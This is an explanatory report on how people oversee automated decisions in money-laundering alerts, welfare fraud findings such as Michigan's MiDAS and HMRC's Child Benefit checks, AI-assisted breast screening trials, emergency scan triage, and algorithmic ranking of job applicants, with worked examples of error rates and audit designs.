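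Most money-laundering alerts are false. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) puts the share at over 90% across the industry, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* says it can exceed 98%. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) found that over 97% of the alerts on accounts were false in real banking data with about half a million flagged transfers. These figures are a few years old, but *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, still describes "excessive" false alerts as a problem that machine learning could help address.

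In the half-million transfers, however, an alert counted as false if the transfer had not ended up in a suspicious activity report. If an officer wrongly dismissed a real case of money laundering, the data recorded a false alarm.

Banks rarely learn whether the suspicious activity reports they file were right. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million of them in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so the government can't tell banks. Another GAO report recommends that the Justice Department help develop a way to collect government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations. Until banks get that feedback, a classifier trained on past reports mainly learns what officers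 tend to report.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank that tested closing its lowest-scoring alerts automatically, without showing them to investigators. Most of those alerts are probably harmless, and closing them gives investigators more time for the rest. But the bank still needs to audit a random sample of the closed alerts, or it will not notice laundering that gets low scores.

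### When a fraud flag takes away income

Flagging a person can do more lasting harm than flagging a payment. A Brazilian bank that marks one of its customers for fraud must refuse all their Pix payments, incoming and outgoing, except for refunds, and the mark lasts five years. Customers have had a formal right to contest the mark only since September 2026, with a decision due within seven days. A wrong fraud flag on a benefit claim can cost someone the money they live on.

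Michigan's MiDAS system decided unemployment fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. It used fixed rules and did not learn from data. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If they did not reply within 10 or 14 days, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead anyone.

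Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, did not respond to a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account. The agency did not warn people in the questionnaire that failing to respond would count against them. It demanded $34,475 from Cahoo, including a $28,380 penalty.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93% figure mentioned earlier comes from a first, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

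In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Comparing two sets of records can reveal an overpayment but not intent, and the penalty depended on intent. In other cases, there was no overpayment. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and then claims benefits, an agency that averages those wages over all 13 weeks will wrongly conclude that the person earned $500 a week while claiming. Such averaging caused 72% of the reversals in staff-handled cases that the state had reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

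Human involvement did not prevent these errors because, as the district court noted, staff applied the same rules as the computer. A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended. But under that proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, which would have made it easier to agree.

Appeals did not make up for this. People had 30 days to object, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for two agency supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, FindLaw). The court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no ongoing benefits and could have appealed before the agency took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. The affected residents waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according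 to the University of Michigan (2024).

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies. But human review does not help claimants if there are too few reviewers. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but honest claimants in the same queue also had to wait.

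In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, people were involved from the start. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a model that learned from data to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Officials then examined the highest-scoring claims, according to an article on the AI Incident Database. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. That figure counts the people harmed by the whole anti-fraud policy, so it is not an error rate for the model.

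The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully processing applicants' nationality, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* reports. The regulator also called the tax authority's approach discriminatory. In its annual report for 2023, it warned that "very little has changed" in how government agencies use algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

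Officials can treat every case they see alike and still produce a discriminatory result. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, and the model sends officials 200 claims from the first group and 1,000 from the second. In both groups, 95% of the claims sent are honest, and officials accuse 10% of the honest claimants they examine. They will accuse 19 innocent people in the first group and 95 in the second. None of the officials could see this from their own cases, so someone has to compare the groups' review rates across all claims.

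### Checking before or after the action

A British case shows how much the order of checks matters. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, compared Child Benefit claims with travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. This data matching involved no machine learning. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) examines what went wrong.

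In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because the parent still appeared to be working in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining parents while it asked for proof of residence, and 61% of them turned out to be ineligible. Those staff were not available when the full programme began in August 2025. HMRC decided the payroll check was too complicated for temporary staff to do at the start, so it moved the check to the end, after payments had stopped. The travel data also had gaps, so parents who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland appeared never to have returned.

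HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in this first round. By late July 2026 it had closed about 23,700 of them and confirmed that some 14,400 of the parents, or 61%, were eligible, according to its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 parents were eligible. Thousands of families lost payments they were due. HMRC attributes the higher share of eligible parents partly to letting people confirm their residence by phone, without documents, so the pilot and the first round are not directly comparable.

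Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records and given parents a month to reply before suspending payments. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed, the family was ineligible. The new process therefore still flags many eligible families, but they keep their payments if they reply in time.

That extra month of payments costs little. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month. If each of the 9,300 ineligible parents from the first round had one child, paying them all for another month would have cost about £1.1 million, less than 2% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. HMRC could also have tried to recover the overpayments.

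Whether to stop a suspicious payment before investigating it should depend on which mistake is harder to undo. A bank should hold a suspicious instant transfer while it investigates, because releasing the money is the harder mistake to undo. An agency should keep paying a benefit while it investigates, since wrongly stopping the money usually does harm that is more difficult to reverse.

| Action | Checks that belong before it | Checks that belong after it |
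|---|---|---|
| Releasing an instant transfer | Automatic score; for held payments, an analyst's review and questions to the customer | Recovery; audits of payments that passed or expired unreviewed |
| Approving a card payment | Automatic score | Analyst's review of the account; customer disputes |
| Filing a money-laundering report | Officer's full review, with further monitoring if needed | Feedback from the authorities; random checks of dismissed alerts |
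| Stopping a benefit or imposing a penalty | Check of existing records; time to reply; a person's judgment of intent | Appeal; prompt repayment; comparison of error rates between groups |

Checks after the action work better if the people harmed do not have to request them. HMRC automatically restored payments to about 40% of the eligible parents by mid-November 2025, after bringing back a simpler payroll check. To get compensation, parents had to show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 only 51 had received any, £3,200 in total. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a sign of how parents had experienced the process, but it may also mean that few parents knew they could ask or thought it worth the effort.

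## Medical imaging: replacing, ordering or adding a reading

Breast screening is less hurried than payment review, and European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Norway the two work independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a 2 or more, two or three radiologists meet to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that 7.2% of examinations went to such a meeting in 2024. Radiologists recalled 3.2% of the women screened and found cancer in 0.63% of those screened. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less.

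The second reader can catch a cancer that the first missed, and a false alarm can be dismissed at the meeting. If both readers miss a cancer, there is no meeting, and nobody notices until the woman has symptoms or comes back for her next mammogram.

AI can enter this process in five ways, which leave people with different chances to catch an error.

| Use of AI | What the radiologist sees | Errors that people can still catch |
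|---|---|---|
| Choosing how many people read the image | The image, sometimes with the AI's marks | Any, but for most images only one person can catch a miss |
| Marking suspicious areas | The marks, either from the start or after a first judgment | Any, unless the marks lead both readers to the same mistake |
| Replacing one reader | The image alone; the AI's findings at the meeting | The AI's misses, if the remaining reader spots them; its false alarms, at the meeting |
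| Acting as a third reader | The image alone; the AI's findings at the meeting | The AI's misses, if either reader spots them; its false alarms, at the meeting |
| Clearing normal images | Nothing, for the cleared images | None on cleared images until symptoms or the next screening |

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, combined the first two uses. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each one that scored 10. The radiologists saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas only when the score was 8 or higher (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*).

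About 90% of the mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. So 100 mammograms needed about 110 readings instead of the 200 needed with two readers each, which is close to the 44% reduction that the trial measured.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

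| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which come to light between two screenings regardless of how the readers judged the mammogram. A detection rate counts only the cancers the readers found, not the ones they missed.

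In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the three-dimensional mammograms of 46 interval cancers. They judged that 17% were clear misses, 41% had not been visible at all, and the rest had shown faint signs. An AI marked the right place in 35% of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 24%, so a study that counts every high score as a detection overstates how many cancers the AI found.

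MASAI was designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse than double reading, with "much worse" set at 20% more interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arrangement passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is a stronger claim than this result supports.

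The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Lund University says that the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real benefit. The next screening round would be a better test, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mostly found them early.

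The trial also tested single reading and marking together, so it doesn't show how single reading would work without the marks. Hospitals may also now buy newer software than the trial used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%).

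### When radiologists choose which images to read with AI

PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 463,094 women at 12 sites. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

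Vara's AI labelled 57% of the mammograms "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these without help, and an alert showing where to look again appeared only if they found nothing. The remaining mammograms had neither a label nor an alert.

Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the mammograms labelled normal and then went back to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for difficult images. The comparison group therefore ended up with more of the suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis, weighting the data to compare similar mammograms read by the same sets of radiologists.

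The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment. Before it, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After it, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without before the adjustment, and 6.7 and 5.7 after it. The adjustment may well be right. The researchers ran several checks, including one with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none.

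About 60% of the extra cancers found (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. PRAIM also had no data yet on interval cancers, so its results cannot show how many cancers everyone missed.

The safety net provides more direct evidence. Its alert appeared 2,233 times, after a radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

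### Replacing one reader or adding a third

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, tested whether an AI could replace one or both of the radiologists who read each mammogram. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than the two radiologists did (confidence interval 0% to 9%), and the AI alone did about as well as the pair. Since every woman had all three readings, differences between groups of women could not distort the result. But because a second radiologist was always present, the study could not test whether radiologists read differently when they know the only other reader is a machine.

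*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of design for 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case with the AI's top score then went to the consensus meeting, along with the cases the radiologists had picked.

| | Cases at the meeting | Women recalled | Cancers found |
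|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and the AI (estimated) | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

The third reader found ten more cancers but also added 861 cases to discuss and 149 recalls. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they suggest that counting cancers alone could make replacing a reader look better than it is. The study also doesn't show what all three readers missed, because it counted only cancers that at least one of them had flagged.

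Adding a reader takes time, and extra meetings and recalls offset some of the time saved by replacing one. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for a consensus case and an hour for a recall. On those figures, replacing one radiologist in the German study would save 256 hours of reading but add about 108 hours of meetings and recalls. The third reader would save no reading time and add about 328 hours, or 33 hours for each extra cancer detected.

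Radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of their time. If the recall rate then rose from 3.2% to about 4.8%, the extra appointments would use up all the time saved.

The consensus meeting can also reject the AI's correct findings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested replacing the second reader with AI on the records of 50,000 women from two centres in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The radiologists who settled disagreements removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later proved to have cancer. When an AI detects a cancer earlier than people do, the decision will often rest with people who cannot see it.

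The AI may also fail to read some mammograms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study in Aberdeen in which an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. The AI could not read the images of another 1,260 because it does not accept their type of examination. People were reading every mammogram anyway, so no woman went without a reading. A programme that has replaced its second radiologist with AI needs to detect such a failure the same day and have someone available to read the mammograms instead.

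*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three addressed different questions. MASAI is the relevant study for a hospital that wants to give most mammograms one reader. ScreenTrustCAD is a closer match for a hospital that plans to replace a radiologist with AI, though it does not cover interval cancers or any change in how the remaining radiologist reads.

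### Urgent scans: when the harm is delay

In emergency work, AI often changes only the order in which radiologists read scans. Diagnostic Imaging's *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (2026) quotes a radiologist whose weekend shift may begin with 60 to 70 waiting cases. With 60 cases at six minutes each, a patient with bleeding in the brain would wait almost three hours on average if the radiologist read the scans in random order. If the AI flagged ten scans, including that patient's, and the radiologist read those first, the average wait would fall to 27 minutes.

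If the AI misses the bleed, the scan goes behind the ten flagged ones and waits about three and a half hours. The radiologist still reads it, so the error delays the diagnosis by half an hour rather than preventing it, though that delay can matter a lot for the brain. False alarms lengthen the wait. With 30 flagged scans, a flagged bleed waits an hour and a half and a missed one almost four and a half hours.

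Flags add up when software checks for many conditions at once. Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026) mentions a tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that checks one CT scan for 14 conditions. If each check had a specificity of 98% and their errors were independent, about a quarter of scans showing none of the conditions would get at least one flag. Hospitals may also run several products side by side, and Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes three products, each with its own definition of "urgent". Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can slow down radiologists, who have to work out which detections are real.

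Oversight is easier when AI only orders the scans than in most other uses, because radiologists eventually read every scan. The hospital can list every urgent finding the AI failed to flag and check how long those patients waited. It can also set a maximum wait for unflagged scans, so that a run of false alarms cannot delay one all night.

### Wrong marks and lost skill

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that a wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced radiologists. A second radiologist protects against this only if the same suggestion doesn't mislead both. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated several arrangements and found that automation bias made results worse with more than one reader but better with a single reader. This makes sense if the AI is accurate, because relying on it improves a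 single reader's decisions, but two readers who both rely on it no longer give independent opinions.

PRAIM provides weak evidence that a reassuring label can have a similar effect. Among mammograms the AI had labelled normal, radiologists in the comparison group, who did not use the AI viewer for their reports, found 2.3 cancers per 10,000, while those in the AI group found 1.3. Radiologists in the AI group also spent about half as long on these images as on unlabelled ones (a median of 16 seconds against 30). However, these rates are based on only 45 cancers in total, the groups were not randomly assigned, and the AI group actually recalled slightly more of these women. The difference is still a reason to test the label in a randomised trial.

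People who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

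The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, and it covered only a few months before and after AI was introduced. It also examined a live procedure, in which the doctor has to steer a camera as well as look at the images. The results therefore don't show that radiology would see a drop of the same size. A screening programme could measure any drop among its own radiologists by having them read a random share of mammograms without AI each month, since it would rely on their unaided reading whenever the software failed.

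### Clearing mammograms with no human reading

In September 2026 Vara received a CE mark, which allows a medical device onto the European market, for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist must read each of the others. The mark covers only organised screening, not women who already have symptoms. RT Medical states that no regulator, including the FDA, had authorised anything like it in breast imaging. In American programmes, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the AI would replace the only reader.

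Although the feature is approved, Vara writes that programmes will not start using it immediately, and whether they can will depend on national guidelines. In 2025 the European Society of Breast Imaging still described AI as an optional aid whose findings radiologists may always overrule (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). Radiologists cannot overrule a report if no one opens the image.

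The best argument for clearing comes from PRAIM's numbers. For every 10,000 women, the AI labelled about 5,670 mammograms normal. At the study's average reading times, two radiologists would spend about 120 hours on those and find one cancer, and about 160 hours on the rest and find 61. Reading the mammograms labelled normal also led to 66 recalls, 65 for women in whom doctors found no cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when people read everything. But a programme could keep the safety net and still have people read the normal mammograms, so the gain from the safety net does not offset the cancers missed by clearing mammograms unread. Clearing would miss the one cancer per 10,000 women, plus any that radiologists would have found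 if the label had not been there.

This was also a calculation, since radiologists in PRAIM could read every image. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, makes the same point about the company's headline study. The closest to a direct test is AITIC, a trial of Transpara in Córdoba, Spain. According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, the trial assessed 31,301 women's examinations both by double reading and by a strategy in which no human read the low-risk ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that partly autonomous screening was at least as effective as double reading, but that programmes must weigh better detection against more recalls. As in ScreenTrustCAD, each woman had both kinds of reading. That is safer for the women but makes the test less direct, because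 double reading could still catch a cancer that the AI missed.

Vara addresses the remaining risk with a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks each site's equipment, daily performance signals, detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. The experience of NHS sites shows why such monitoring is needed. When they tried Google's mammography AI on live cases, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

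Monitoring can quickly detect some failures, such as a new X-ray machine that makes the AI clear 80% of mammograms instead of 57%. It is much worse at detecting a small rise in missed cancers. A site that screens 20,000 women a year finds about 124 cancers and, on PRAIM's figures, the AI would wrongly clear about two that radiologists would have found. If that number tripled, the site would find four fewer cancers a year, but chance alone commonly moves the yearly total by 11 in either direction. Interval cancers would not reveal the change quickly either, since they take up to two years to appear and a site this size has only about 30 a year.

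As with the unflagged payments, small random audits would rarely find a missed cancer, so sites would do better to pool their results and concentrate on mammograms that the software only just classified as normal. They could also regularly run images of confirmed cancers from their own machines through the software and count how many it clears. This takes almost no radiologist time, but a site with new equipment would have to wait until it had collected enough cancers to test.

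Clearing would save less reading time than the shortage of radiologists might suggest, about 20 hours a month for the site with 20,000 women. A programme could therefore return to full reading fairly easily when monitoring shows the need. It can also reasonably wait for a trial that follows cleared women long enough to count their interval cancers.

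## Hiring: overseeing a ranked list when most applicants are never seen

Employers routinely leave most job applications unread, whereas leaving mammograms unread is new and contested. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that one company, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to review. Applicants the software did not recommend were unlikely to advance.

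### From application to rejection

Suppose 1,200 people apply for an accounting job. The online form begins with screening questions, and a fixed rule rejects the 200 applicants who say they have no accounting degree. Some of them may hold a professional qualification that is just as good, but nobody will read their applications.

A classifier then scores the other 1,000. Some tools compare the résumé with the job posting. Pymetrics instead had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, it trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database.

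The software sorts 1,000 applicants by score, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and invites five people to interview. The 980 applicants whose applications the recruiter never reads receive a rejection or hear nothing.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 would do the job very well, and 12 of them are in the top 20. That is a good ranking, since 20 random applications would contain only one strong applicant on average. A recruiter with perfect judgment will notice that the software was wrong about the other eight and will choose all five interviewees from the 12. But 38 strong applicants are below the cut, and one of them is ranked 400th. To reach that person, the recruiter would have to read another 380 applications, which would take 19 hours at three minutes each.

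The employer has little reason to spend those 19 hours, because it already has five good people to interview. The misses harm the applicants. If the software gives lower scores to people who took time off for an illness, for example, most of them will never reach a recruiter who could see that the gap doesn't matter.

### Why there is no right answer to check against

Customers report many of the frauds that a bank misses, and some missed cancers are found between screenings. An employer may wait a year or more to learn whether it hired well, and even then it has only imperfect measures, such as a manager's rating, which depends partly on the manager. It does not learn how the people it turned away would have performed, a problem known as selective labels.

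The classifier therefore has to learn from a substitute for good performance. At pymetrics the substitute was resemblance to current employees. An applicant who would do the job well, but differently from them, could get a low score, and the employer's records would never show that this was a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not say how well the software picked suitable applicants.

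This also makes it hard to judge whether a recruiter who rejects the top-ranked applicant and interviews the 15th has corrected an error or made one. Researchers therefore set a task with a known answer, or measure something other than quality, such as how often recruiters choose women.

### Experiments with recruiters

In an older experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications for mathematical ability. He knew the applicants' maths scores from an international test of adult skills, but the scores were not obvious from the résumés. Some recruiters worked without AI, some with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some with one that was right 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel", and the study became a well-known warning about relying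 on good AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same results.

| Recruiters' help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have judged 37 of the 44 applications correctly. The recruiters who used it averaged 33, so they must have overruled an average of at least four correct recommendations each. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

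Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same gap between the two groups with AI. The gap in plain accuracy was one percentage point. It was statistically significant only on a measure that took recruiters' confidence into account, and barely so. The groups had also read different descriptions of their AI, one "performing very well" and the other "performing well", which may have affected how hard they worked.

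The objection is convincing for predicting a maths score but weaker for choosing an employee. An employer never sees how most applicants would have performed, so it cannot show that its software is right about 85% of them.

Studies of real hiring give mixed evidence on whether people should follow the software. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that following a hiring algorithm leads employers to better or less conventional applicants, including Hoffman, Kahn and Li's 2018 work on managers' discretion. They also cite a study in which people who used an algorithm's recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. Li and colleagues, discussed in the audit section, found no sign that strict recruiters were spotting quality missing from the records, which is a reason to be wary of overrides based on instinct.

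Following the software does more harm when the software is biased. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises a University of Washington experiment in which people without AI selected candidates of different races at equal rates. With recommendations from an AI that favoured one race, they selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, though the average may be much lower. The participants followed the AI far more readily than Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. One possible reason is that when two candidates look about equally good, accepting a recommendation seems to have no downside. Each choice can then be defensible on its own, and the bias appears only when someone looks at the choices together.

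Recruiters may do better when they can search for candidates themselves. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study that compared three kinds of candidate list on a real recruitment platform. Lists from recruiters who searched a database of CVs were fairer to both genders than lists from AI alone, and lists that combined the two were fairest. The study was not a randomised trial, and gender balance does not show that the lists included the best candidates. But a recruiter who searches the database can find people the AI left out, unlike one who reads only the top 20.

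### Whether a fairer ranking survives the recruiter

Some employers and job platforms try to correct the ranking by moving candidates from under-represented groups higher up. This helps only if recruiters choose them. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) found that fairer rankings can help candidates from minority groups get selected in online hiring.

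Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked online participants to choose one or three people from lists of 10 or 20 fictional candidates. Half the candidates had signs of a non-European background, such as a foreign name or school. Giving both groups equally visible positions did not necessarily produce equal shortlists. The result also depended on the task and the interface, including whether participants had to click to see a candidate's details. According to Bommasani and colleagues, participants shortlisted people from the bottom half of the list between 18% and 31% of the time. Some of this preference for candidates near the top is reasonable if the order reflects suitability, but these lists were short enough to read in full.

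With 1,000 applicants, changing the order could matter much more, because moving someone from 25th to 15th determines whether a recruiter reads their application at all. Fabris and colleagues did not test lists of that length.

### Four ways to oversee the list

| Design | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample from below the cut | Estimate how many good applicants the ranking buries | Find most of them |
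| Hide the score until the recruiter has judged | Keep the score from swaying the first judgment | Change who is on the list |
| Show the shortlist in random order | Stop recruiters from favouring whoever is at the top | Change who is on the list |
| Compare selection rates by group | Reveal a gap between groups among all 1,000 applicants | Show which individuals deserved a place |

Sampling applications from below the cut is a poor way to rescue individuals, but over many vacancies it can show how many strong applicants the ranking misses. If the recruiter for the accounting job reads 20 random applications from the 980, the person ranked 400th has a 2% chance of being among them, and there is a 45% chance that the sample contains none of the 38 strong applicants. An employer that does this for 50 similar vacancies will have read 1,000 such applications and found about 39 strong applicants.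 It can then estimate that each list has about 38 below the cut, and check whether they tend to come from the same group. These findings still depend on the recruiter's opinion of who is strong, so the employer should also interview some of the people it finds.

Hiding the score means the recruiter judges first, a practice with some of the best support in the research on mammograms. It could also matter under Colorado's presumption about scores a recruiter has seen, which the section on the law covers. Its weakness in hiring is that the recruiter knows everyone on the shortlist scored well.

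An employer can fix this by combining the two designs. It could give the recruiter 16 applications from the top of the ranking and four random ones from further down, without marking which are which. The pile would still contain about ten strong applicants for the five interviews, and the recruiter would judge the four lower-ranked applications without knowing their rank. The employer would need five times as many vacancies to gather the same amount of evidence as with samples of 20, but the recruiter would do no extra reading.

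Random order works well if the recruiter reads the whole shortlist, but a recruiter who stops after five loses whatever the ranking got right. Random order can also show whether some recruiters are choosing by position. When every recruiter sees the same 20 people in a different order, the people shown first should be chosen no more often than those shown last.

An employer that can run only two of these checks should use the mixed pile and the comparison of selection rates, because the others improve decisions only about the 20 people who have already reached the recruiter.

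### Auditing selection rates

A selection-rate audit needs no information about job performance, which makes it practical in hiring. The auditor works out the share of each group that the software selected and divides it by the share for the group it selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, who had the highest rate. The impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Under this American guidance, a ratio below 0.8 suggests "adverse impact" if the difference is also statistically significant. Such a finding can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

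It passed because that figure combined all its positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them. Those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants.

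Merging results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose the software handles two jobs with the same number of applicants, half Black and half White. For the first job, it recommends 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, it recommends 65% of Black applicants and 56.6% of White applicants. The combined rates are 52.5% and 58.3%, the same as at pymetrics, and their ratio is 0.90.

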